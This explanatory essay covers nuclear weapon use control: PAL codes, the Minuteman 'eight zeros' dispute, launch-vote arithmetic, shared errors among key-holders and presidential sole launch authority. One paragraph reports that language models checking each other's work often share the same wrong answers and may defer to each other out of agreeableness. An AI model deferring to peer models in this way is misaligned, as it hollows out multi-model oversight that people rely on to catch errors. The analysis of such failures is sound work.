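*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how Sandia, which helped develop the locks, treated "use control" as a discipline separate from safety and security. The safety switches in a warhead guard against accidents. They respond to signals that are very unlikely to arise by chance, and those signals need not be secret. The code for a permissive action link (PAL) must be secret because the lock has to resist someone who is deliberately trying to arm the weapon.

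The first locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later ones had four-digit combinations that could be split between two people, so that neither knew all of it. When the combination was split, the PAL also enforced a two-person rule.

Engineers then developed a series of electronic locks, classed by category. Category A, for missiles, was an electromechanical switch with a four-digit code, which the crew entered through a portable device. Category B, for bombs, let a pilot enter the code from the cockpit. Four digits allow only 10,000 combinations, so such a lock needs either a guard or a limit on guesses. Later category B models limited the number of attempts.

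Category D had six-digit codes, and one weapon could accept several of them, so a headquarters could unlock a chosen group of weapons with a single message. Other codes were for training or for disabling the weapon. Category F extended the code to twelve digits, which allows a trillion combinations. In both categories, entering too many wrong codes or tampering with the lock disables the weapon until a weapons plant rebuilds it. This comes close to Wiesner's fourth aim. A thief could still take the weapon, and might use its nuclear material for something else, but could not simply set it off.

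Longer codes and tamper protection did nothing, however, about the people who legitimately received the code.

### Slow adoption

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top government priority that March. Installation had begun by then, but the Jupiters in Turkey, the most worrying case, had no PALs when the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962. Even the quickest of Wiesner's alternatives would have taken another eight months to complete. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. The dual-key system was in place throughout the crisis, but Kennedy was evidently unwilling to depend on it.

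The US military resisted PALs for years. According to Bellovin, commanders eventually accepted them because locked weapons gave them more freedom. In a crisis, they could move weapons out of storage sites, where an enemy might destroy them all at once, and still control their use. The locks therefore also helped ensure that some weapons would survive for an authorized launch, which probably did more to win acceptance than arguments about unstable soldiers launching weapons without authorization.

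Coverage was still incomplete. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, and the US secretary of defence learned that many of the tactical nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installing the PALs took another two years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed in 1962 only as a stopgap for a limited set of weapons.

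### The eight zeros

The more serious doubt about the Minuteman missile is whether its coded locks secured it at all. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) recounts Blair's conversation about them with Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. SAC had set them to eight zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in any other digit. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

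The press covered the story widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that the military had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). It also said that crews do not keep the codes in their launch centres, according to a summary by Commonplace Facts (2020).

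Blair answered in 2015 with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. They support some of his claims better than others.

A Minuteman technical manual, as revised in June 1973, confirms that the panel's eight code switches were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and a picture shows them in that position. By itself this proves little, because people might leave any combination lock at zeros when it is not in use.

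In the launch checklist in the same manual, a crew member enabled the missiles by turning a single switch, and no step required anyone to enter a code. The March 1978 version adds a step requiring the crew to insert an unlock code before turning the switch. Blair writes that no earlier manual in the series, which goes back to 1962, mentions such codes.

According to SAC's official history for 1977, the command needed to remove the enabling code from the launch centre to eliminate the centre's "independent launch capability". This establishes that until 1977 the crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The history is the strongest of the documents because SAC's own historians wrote it in 1978, long before the dispute about zeros.

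It is less clear whether the code itself consisted of eight zeros. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to a second panel, which sent the enabling command. The equipment may therefore have held a real code, which the crew released by setting the switches to zeros. If so, the Pentagon's denial was literally true, and Blair was wrong in 2004 to call the zeros the "secret unlock code". In 2015 he made the narrower claim that the panel had to be set to zeros before a launch.

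Blair is right about who had access to the code, which is the point that matters for control. McNamara was mistaken about this, and the Pentagon's denial addressed only the digits. Whatever the digits were, the lock did not stop the crews, who were best placed to launch without authority. Blair also objects that the reply to Congress described the outside-code procedure as the practice of the 1970s without mentioning that SAC had introduced it in 1977.

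Blair says SAC left the code with the crews because it worried far more about locks blocking a wartime launch than about unauthorized launches. This is plausible, since SAC refused to put destruct mechanisms on its missiles for a similar reason, but it rests mainly on his account, because the documents he quotes do not show SAC's reasons. It is also unclear what the White House intended for these missiles. NSAM 160 covered only weapons in the NATO commands, but officials were at least considering a lock for Minuteman by August 1963, the date of a document titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman" in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

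McNamara knew the locks existed and inferred that they worked. An inspector who asked only whether Minuteman missiles had coded locks could have made the same mistake. To find out whether a lock protects anything, an inspector has to ask who knows the code and check the answer with the people who operate the lock.

### Rivet Save

SAC's immediate reason for changing the system was to let crew members sleep. For years it had hoped to save money by employing fewer Minuteman crews. Each crew would then go on alert more often, so SAC decided to let one officer nap while the other kept watch. This weakened the two-person rule, and SAC needed something to make up for it.

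SAC called the programme Rivet Save. It first removed the enabling code from the launch centres. It then installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew entered an unlock code, which they would receive in the launch order.

Blair had been campaigning for such a change since he left the Air Force in 1974. In a 1977 article, he and Garry Brewer argued that terrorists might seize a launch centre and that working locks would be a crucial barrier. In his 2004 column, Blair mentions this campaign just before noting that SAC activated the locks in 1977. The SAC history he quoted in 2015 suggests that staffing had more to do with the decision, though both could have contributed.

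Under the old system, two officers who agreed to break the rules could enable their missiles, and then needed only a second crew to send the other launch vote. After 1977, crews could not unlock a missile however many of them conspired, and neither could intruders who captured a launch centre.

The code that unlocks the weapon arrives inside the launch order, so the lock would also open for an order based on a false alarm. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

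### Submarines and the British exception

The US Navy held out longest against locks that need an outside code, and it had better reasons than SAC. A submarine at sea is hard to capture, no foreign troops have custody of its weapons, and it can be difficult to reach with a message. A lock would therefore have been less useful against theft than on land, and more likely to block a genuine order.

The Navy relied on a procedure that required several keys, announcements over the public address system and most of the crew, instead of a coded lock. An officer who wanted to start a war would have struggled to hide his plan from his shipmates. But the key-holders all served under one captain on the same vessel, often out of contact with anyone else. If the captain had persuaded them that an order was genuine, nobody ashore could have stopped the launch by withholding a code.

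That changed in 1997, when the Navy finished installing a coded control device on its Trident submarines. The device locks the submarine's launch system rather than the individual warheads. Even if every officer agrees, the crew cannot launch without information that arrives with the launch order.

Britain chose not to put PALs on its own nuclear weapons. Twigge and Scott write that the head of the RAF's Bomber Command therefore had de facto control of the country's strategic nuclear arsenal in 1962, as well as delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union in certain circumstances. The commander at the time, Sir Kenneth Cross, recalled that he repeatedly tried to contact the Air Ministry and SAC during the Cuban missile crisis, but nobody answered. One of his senior officers instead remembered Cross being in continuous communication with both. If Cross's memory was accurate, he acted on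 his own initiative during the crisis, with no locks on the weapons to stop him from going further.

The Royal Navy opposed coded locks in the 1960s partly because it believed senior officers could be trusted to obey orders and considered the locks an insult to them. The crews of Britain's Trident submarines still don't need a code from ashore to launch their missiles. Usually only one of the submarines is on patrol, and if its crew needed a code from London, an enemy who destroyed London first might also prevent the submarine from launching.

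## Launch votes and the arithmetic of requiring several approvals

An American missile crew, unlike a British Trident crew, cannot launch until it receives a code from outside. After the president orders a strike, officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon convert the order into an Emergency Action Message, which according to Knight-Boyle is an encrypted text of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen strike plan, the launch time, codes to verify that the message is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. The command center could send it within a minute of hearing from the president, and crews would have it seconds later.

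### From the message to the key turn

To check a launch order, the officers in a Minuteman launch centre take a Sealed Authenticator System card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the order is valid. The officers then enter the strike plan's number into their computers, which replaces the missiles' peacetime targets in the open ocean with the plan's targets. Finally, they unlock the missiles with the code from the message and wait for the launch time.

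The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the last steps a crew would have taken at Delta One, a launch centre that is now a museum. Each officer would put a launch key in a console and strap into a chair. The commander would read out the code letters, and the deputy would check and repeat each one. They would then turn their keys in unison. The two switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. Wiese adds that today's crews must turn three other switches at the same moment as the key.

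A missile could leave its silo as little as two minutes after the crew received the order and would reach its target about half an hour later.

Submarines take longer to launch their missiles, about 15 minutes. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the fire-control key. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. All four are on the same vessel, and no second crew has to agree.

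### Two votes out of five

On land, five two-officer crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles. When a crew turns its keys, it casts one launch vote, which can go to any number of the squadron's missiles. Two votes from different crews are enough for a launch, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*.

Knight-Boyle points out that a launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused, but this is true only if the six make up three whole crews. Both members of a crew have to turn their keys, so four officers in four different crews could stop a launch by refusing, because only one crew could then vote and a launch needs two votes. If six officers refused at random, the remaining four would form two complete crews in only 10 of the 210 possible combinations, or about 5 percent of the time. Partners would probably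 influence each other, though, so refusals would tend to fall in the same crews and block fewer votes.

Even if all ten officers refused, an airborne backup might still allow a launch. The second vote can come from a command aircraft instead of another launch centre. Wiese quotes an officer as saying that if all the crews in a missile complex were "compromised in some way", the missiles could be set to accept radio commands from the aircraft.

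Crews must also answer a prompt every six hours by sending the missiles a stand-down command. If they don't answer within ten minutes, the equipment cuts them out of the launch sequence and can accept a command from an aircraft. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* rejects speculation that this gives the United States an automatic "dead hand". The missiles still need a valid launch code from outside, the command aircraft are not normally in the air, and another crew can answer a missed prompt.

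A 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message and carry out every step in time. One minus that probability is the rate of false refusals. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained the instruction, and Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The services also test the radio link between the aircraft and the silos. Connectivity of 99 percent is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable. The results are classified. Hayes notes that the military's calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target assumes that someone has properly issued a valid order, so it gives no information about false approvals.

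### Malmstrom, October 1962

The Air Force bypassed the two-vote rule on the first Minuteman missiles it put on alert. When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, it was still building its first Minuteman field, at Malmstrom in Montana. A launch required commands from two launch centres, and only one was finished.

General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), told the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the ten missiles that were ready. Hallsell (2021), the missile wing's historian, writes in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* that Andrus's airmen altered the equipment so that the one centre could supply both commands. Two crews would have sat in it together and turned their keys at the same time. The first missile went on alert on 27 October, and all ten were on alert within five days. Hallsell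 (2022) adds in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* that nobody was entirely sure the missiles would work, because the manufacturer had not finished testing them.

Scott Sagan gave a more alarming version before he published his book on the subject, which Connor reported in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*. Sagan claimed that officers at Malmstrom had given themselves the independent ability to launch without authorization from Washington, and that someone altered the evidence during a later investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out.

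In both accounts, the Air Force bypassed the safeguard. Hallsell says the initiative came from the top of SAC rather than from officers at the base, and he does not mention tampering with evidence. The two accounts are compatible if Power wanted the missiles ready and subordinates later hid what they had done to achieve it.

Hallsell describes another safeguard that makes Sagan's version less alarming. Technicians had locked the silo lids shut and disconnected the explosive charges that would blow them open, so a missile launched by accident would have exploded in its silo. Before a real launch, a maintenance team would have had to reconnect the charges and quickly drive away. Sagan suggested that the launch crews could have fired the missiles immediately on their own, but they could not have done so while the lids stayed locked.

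A launch from the altered centre would still have required four officers, but they would all have been in one room. One persuasive or armed person could have influenced all four, and one misunderstood message would have misled them all. Counting the keys would not have revealed this problem. Andrus later said the weapon system "had not yet been invented that professional airmen could not outsmart".

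### The k-of-n formula

How much protection should two votes out of five give? Suppose there are n key-holders, and each approves a given request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one particular group of j people approves and everyone else refuses is p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). The number of possible groups of that size is C(n, j) = n! / (j! × (n − j)!). Multiplying the two gives the chance that exactly j people approve. The act goes ahead if at least k approve, so:

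P(act goes ahead) = the sum, from j = k to j = n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

If p is the chance that a key-holder approves a request that should fail, the calculation gives the rate of false approvals. If p is the chance that a key-holder approves a valid request, the rate of false refusals is one minus the result.

Suppose each of the five Minuteman crews has a 1 percent chance of voting to launch when it shouldn't, and a 10 percent chance of failing to vote when a valid order arrives. These figures are invented, since the real ones are secret or unknown, and they leave out the protection that the unlock code gives.

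Under the two-vote rule, an invalid order fails if no crew votes for it (a probability of 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 percent) or if exactly one crew does (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 4.8 percent). The probability of a false approval is therefore about 0.1 percent. A valid order fails only if four or five crews fail to vote, which has a probability of about 0.05 percent.

| Votes required | False approval | False refusal |
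|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

The two-vote rule lowers false approvals from a single crew's 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and false refusals from 10 percent to 0.05 percent. In a vault with two locks and only two key-holders, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, but spare key-holders make it possible to reduce both. Requiring all five votes would lose that advantage, because a valid order would fail about two times in five.

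The choice between requiring two votes and requiring three matters only when exactly two crews vote to launch. On these figures, this outcome is about eight times as likely with a valid order as with an invalid one. If valid and invalid orders were equally common, someone who thought a mistaken launch was less than eight times as bad as a failed one should require two votes, while someone who thought it was a hundred times as bad should require three. If invalid orders were much rarer than valid ones, the case for two votes would be stronger.

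In a 1986 article, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed the same choice for organizations that select projects. They called an organization a polyarchy if any one evaluator can accept a project, and a hierarchy if every level must accept it. If each of two evaluators accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. However, it needs fewer evaluations, since the upper level sees only what the lower level has passed.

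Which arrangement works better depends on the quality of the proposals. If most are bad, the hierarchy's strictness is worth the good ones it rejects. Sah and Stiglitz later extended the analysis to committees with thresholds between the two extremes, where a worse pool of proposals justifies requiring more votes. A designer can't safely copy a threshold from one setting to another without knowing how often bad requests arrive in each.

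### Errors that key-holders share

The figure of one in ten billion depends on the crews' errors being independent. A committee under James Fletcher, which reviewed Minuteman's safety for the Air Force while the missile was still in development, rejected that assumption as "not appropriate when considering the actions of people in similar environments" (U.S. Air Force, *Fletcher Committee Report*, 1961). The committee had no systematic data, but it observed that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts.

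The committee also doubted the extremely low probabilities of accidental launch that Minuteman's designers had worked to. The committee thought it much more likely that the designers had missed the worst way the system could go wrong, and concluded that such figures "have very little meaning". The same objection applies to the bottom row of the table.

Engineers can allow for common-cause errors with the simple beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction of each component's failures comes from a cause that affects every component at once. If a tenth of each crew's 1 percent error rate is of this kind, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all five crews vote wrongly together, and each crew has a 0.9 percent chance of making a separate mistake.

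The shared error raises the rate of false approvals under unanimity from one in ten billion to about 0.1 percent, a ten-million-fold increase. Requiring all five crews to approve is then only about ten times as safe as relying on one. Under the two-vote rule, the rate rises only from 0.1 percent to about 0.18 percent. Moving from two votes to five would prevent fewer than half of the remaining false approvals, while raising false refusals from 0.05 percent to 41 percent. Almost all of that benefit comes from the third vote, after which almost all the remaining false approvals come from the shared error.

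Shared faults have caused trouble in nuclear forces several times. In November 1961, the failure of a single relay station in Colorado cut SAC's headquarters off from the North American air defence command and several early-warning sites at the same moment. PrivacyTools' *Nuclear close calls* says the lines were supposed to be independent, so the staff thought they were seeing either an extraordinary coincidence or an attack. They prepared the entire ready force for take-off before crews already in the air confirmed that there was no attack. If the staff had known that the lines shared a relay, the silence would have been much weaker evidence of an attack.

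The following October, during the Cuban crisis, the air defence command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. When nothing exploded, it learned that a radar operator had loaded a test tape simulating an attack. Connor also attributes this finding to Sagan.

A common cause can also block valid orders. The American Forces Press Service's *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* describes how one launch centre disrupted a squadron's communications by transmitting in the wrong time slot. Security forces had to survey all 50 launch sites. Officials said backup systems were working, but the faulty centre had still affected missiles it shared with four others.

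Training can give different crews the same weakness. After the cheating scandal at Malmstrom, former launch officers said such cheating was widespread and had gone on for years, according to Time's *High Plains Grifters*. If they were right, two crews in separate centres could easily have had the same gap in their knowledge.

### How dependent is a second checker?

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann proposed a method for estimating this in their 1983 handbook of human reliability, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and intended for power plants. Let N be the chance that the second person would make an error when working alone. The handbook gives five formulas for the chance of that error once the first person has already made one:

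- Zero dependence: N
- Low dependence: (1 + 19N) / 20
- Moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) / 7
- High dependence: (1 + N) / 2
- Complete dependence: 1

If N is 1 percent and dependence is moderate, the second person misses the first one's error about 15 percent of the time. Both people then make the error in about 0.15 percent of cases, compared with 0.01 percent if they were independent. Making the second person more careful hardly helps, because the chance of a miss under this formula cannot fall below one in seven. To do better, a designer has to make the two people less dependent on each other.

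The formulas are conventions based on expert judgement, so they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. Someone also has to decide which level of dependence applies, and two officers who share a room, a commander and a training course could reasonably count as either moderately or highly dependent.

The U.S. Air Force's Fletcher committee made several recommendations that would have reduced this dependence. It wanted a simple barrier to keep the two launch officers from seeing each other during the launch, presumably so that neither could prompt or intimidate the other. It also proposed studying how much adding people who worked elsewhere would improve safety. It thought two people were too few for Minuteman because 50 missiles might launch at once.

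Adding people can itself create shared faults, as Sagan warned about guards. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system as the number of guards grew. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause errors. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments show only that planners must think carefully about the size of a guard force, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. The beta-factor example fits Bunn's view, because the second and third votes helped a good deal even with a shared error.

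AI systems that check each other's work can also share errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong answers, they would agree only a third of the time. Models built on the same base or trained in similar ways tend to make similar errors. Discussion before voting can make this worse, because models trained to be agreeable may give way to each other. A panel of such models may therefore provide far fewer independent judgements than it has members.

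### When any one actor is enough

The opposite of requiring unanimity is letting any one of several actors go ahead alone. In the five-crew example, this raised the rate of false approvals from 1 percent to 4.9 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the general problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. They had in mind cases such as scientists who must each decide whether to publish a dangerous discovery.

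Suppose n well-meaning people can each take some step, and each estimates its value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability F of recognizing this, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − F^n. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person working alone makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one does is 58 percent. Nobody has to be reckless or selfish, because whether the step is taken depends only on the highest estimate in the group.

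Launch votes reduce this problem within a squadron but not between squadrons. The Air Force has nine Minuteman squadrons of five crews each, and any one squadron's missiles would be enough to start a nuclear war. If an invalid order reached all nine and the two-vote rule were the only safeguard, the chance that at least one squadron launched would be about 0.9 percent, assuming independent errors. That is nearly as high as the chance of a single crew making the mistake.

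Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, or agree to leave the decision to the group or to one chosen member. If they can't coordinate, each person can still allow for the curse by recognizing that their decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, which means everyone else has judged the step to be harmful. They will then need stronger evidence before going ahead, much as a sensible bidder in an auction allows for the likelihood that the winner has overpaid.

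The argument depends on errors going in both directions. If everyone in a group is too timid or too attached to the way things are, a lone actor may be the only one to get it right, and a norm of deferring to the group would make its decisions worse. Requiring unanimity prevents the curse but creates the opposite problem, because any one member can then veto a step and the most pessimistic judgement decides for everybody.

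Later writers have used the term for something different. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, and applies the term to a developer that fears catastrophe and trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. The more this developer fears a catastrophe, the more willing it is to race ahead. The danger comes from competition and overconfidence, whereas in the original version the actors share the same goal and random errors alone produce the harm. A second approval inside the developer's organization might not help if everyone in it distrusts the rival equally.

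### Strategic voting under unanimity

All these calculations assume that people vote according to their own evidence, whatever the threshold. The political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that rational jurors might not, and that they could then convict more innocent defendants under a unanimity rule than under a less demanding one.

In their model, each juror privately receives a piece of evidence that points towards guilt or innocence and is usually right. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror whose own evidence points to innocence may therefore reason that, if her vote matters, everyone else must have seen signs of guilt and she is probably wrong. But if every juror always reasoned this way, the others' votes would contain no information. In equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence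 therefore vote to convict some of the time.

Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each of twelve jurors has evidence that is right 80 percent of the time and wants to convict only if at least 90 percent sure. If every juror voted according to their own evidence, a unanimity rule would convict an innocent defendant about four times in a billion. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with evidence of innocence vote to convict 58 percent of the time, and the jury convicts 0.69 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 65 percent of guilty ones.

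A jury that needs only seven votes to convict makes both errors less often, convicting 0.39 percent of innocent defendants and acquitting about 2 percent of guilty ones. Jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence, because one juror's vote now decides the verdict only when the others are almost evenly split.

This reversal depends on the size of the group. With otherwise the same assumptions, five jurors convict 0.46 percent of innocent defendants under a unanimity rule and 0.67 percent under a four-vote rule. Unanimity still produces fewer false convictions, but about 14 times as many as the k-of-n formula predicts.

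The model also assumes that jurors cannot talk before they vote, that they all want the same thing, and that anything short of a unanimous vote to convict leads to acquittal. Peter Coughlan replied in 2000 that real juries can deliberate and that a split jury usually leads to a mistrial. Jurors with similar aims can use a straw poll to pool their evidence honestly and then vote together. Jurors also have much less reason to ignore their own evidence if a single vote for innocence leads to a retrial rather than an acquittal.

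Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in the same year with groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many participants voted against their own evidence, roughly as predicted. But the groups made fewer errors equivalent to wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. The experiment supports the theory's account of individual reasoning more than its prediction about group decisions.

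Deliberation is a less reliable remedy when members want different things. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in 2006 that, under a unanimity rule, members reliably share everything they know only if it is common knowledge that they all have the same preferences. Otherwise, someone who wants a particular outcome may have reason to misrepresent the evidence. This is a more serious problem for a committee whose members represent rival interests than for a jury of strangers.

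Launch crews have little opportunity for such reasoning because they have almost no private evidence. Each crew checks the same message against its own copy of the codes, and none knows what the president saw before giving the order.

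## The US president's power to order a launch alone

Crews can use the codes in a launch order to check where the order came from, but not whether it makes sense. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, points out that military command centres hold all of these codes and the president holds none. A match therefore shows a crew that a command centre sent the order, and the crew assumes that the president asked for it. The president proves his identity to the war room at the Pentagon with a separate code, from a card known as the "biscuit". The defence secretary does not have to confirm anything, although many people believe he does.

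The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's consent. Advisers can try to talk him out of it, but every key below him is used only to authenticate his order or carry it out. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president having this sole authority.

### How the president came to decide alone

Harry Truman did not have this kind of control over the first atomic bombs. The secretary of war and the Army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Japan, which told the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

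On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready within about a week. General George Marshall, the chief of staff, wrote back that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

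Presidential control began as a way to prevent nuclear use. In July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, the military was pressing for custody of the bombs, which still had no locks. Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a policy paper that left the decision to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". The Department of Defense's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear employment guidance reaffirmed that the president is the sole authority. According to Knight-Boyle, the power comes largely from policy tradition of this kind, and its defenders cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief as its legal basis.

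The main argument for sole authority today is speed. A missile can reach the United States from the other side of the world in 30 minutes, or from a nearby submarine in 15. Detecting and assessing the attack and transmitting orders take up much of that time, and experts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Blair puts the time at six minutes or less in some cases, after a briefing that might last only 30 seconds.

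Civilian control and speed support different rules. Keeping the decision away from generals requires that nobody be able to use a weapon without the president's approval, but a second civilian could also be required to agree. Speed is a reason to let the president order a launch alone, and it matters mainly when missiles are on their way or about to be launched. A president who is planning to strike first usually has more time.

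### Permission given in advance

The need for speed also led presidents to delegate some of this authority. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get an order from the president to the forces. In February 1956 Dwight Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would not use every weapon he had. Two months later he authorized air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain commanders order nuclear use in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to do so.

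In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that under this predelegation a subordinate commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place. Predelegation is subject to the unilateralist's curse. A broken communications line could be enough to put the president out of reach, and the relay failure that cut Strategic Air Command off from several warning sites happened later in 1961.

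From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Under these orders, an enemy could not hope to escape retaliation by killing the president. But they also committed the country to its most destructive option when its leaders might not know who had attacked or how.

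In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended revising the orders, and he agreed. Among other changes, Johnson directed commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

Later presidents withdrew more of the permissions. The last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992. Until then, the head of the North American air defence command could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend the United States or Canada, under strict conditions and after repeated attempts to contact civilian leaders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had reduced the benefits.

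Something similar could return during a war. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a president who orders a limited nuclear strike just before evacuating the White House by helicopter. Worried about losing contact, the president might approve further strikes in advance, or release a universal unlock code that lets crews fire all their missiles. The Pentagon and Strategic Command could then order more strikes without him. If he changed his mind, the forces would need new codes, and delivery often takes a full day at a missile base and can take weeks for a submarine at sea.

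### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training to become a Minuteman launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, holding that a launch officer did not need to know the answer. A board recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and Hering appealed and lost. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who made the case widely known, reported that Hering later became a truck driver.

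The Air Force did not want launch officers judging a president's order, because a valid order might fail if many crews demanded to know why it had been given. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that officers presume an order is legal if it comes through the chain of command.

The Air Force could have answered Hering without giving launch officers a veto if someone above them had been required to check the president's judgement, but nobody was.

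### Schlesinger and Milley

In the months before he resigned in 1974, Richard Nixon was drinking heavily and behaving erratically. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told military officials to seek approval from him or from Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, if Nixon ordered a launch.

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did something similar near the end of Donald Trump's first term. He was worried about Trump's behaviour, particularly after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Milley told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He also assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack.

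Neither instruction had legal force. Knight-Boyle notes that officers lower in the launch chain would have had no obligation to follow them, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have been unable to stop an order even if someone had alerted them. The chairman advises the president but does not command forces. An officer who delayed a lawful order while trying to reach the chairman would have risked a court martial and up to five years' confinement in peacetime, or death in wartime.

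Blair thinks Schlesinger's intervention may have been prudent but calls it an unreliable stopgap and a bad precedent. Milley's had the further drawback of placing a general between the president and the weapons, when Truman had claimed the decision to keep it from the military. But if no missiles are on the way, the delay for a phone call does little harm, and the call brings in one more person who might object. Neither president ordered a launch, so nobody knows whether the officers would have phoned first.

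### Who wakes whom

Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes the president from cases where the president wakes the military. Most of the system was built for the first. When satellites detect a launch, warning crews have three minutes to make a preliminary assessment. If the threat looks serious, officers bring the president into an emergency conference, where the head of Strategic Command briefs him on his options. Blair says insiders call the pressure on the president to retaliate quickly "jamming".

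The president might have little help. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, advisers often failed to join the call in time, sometimes leaving the president with only the head of Strategic Command.

The information may also be wrong. Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was once told by phone in the middle of the night that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. He was preparing to wake Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. A second official with a veto would have had the same false information and only the same few minutes to decide.

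When the president contacts the military first about a nuclear strike, officers have time to ask him why. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would then have asked his own operations centre what was going on before doing anything else. Next, he would have considered whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake, and whether a strike would meet the legal tests of necessity, proportionality and distinction between military targets and civilians. If there is no clear reason to be discussing nuclear weapons, an officer's duty is to tell the president "we need more information" rather than simply refuse. The officer must refuse the order if it turns out to be illegal.

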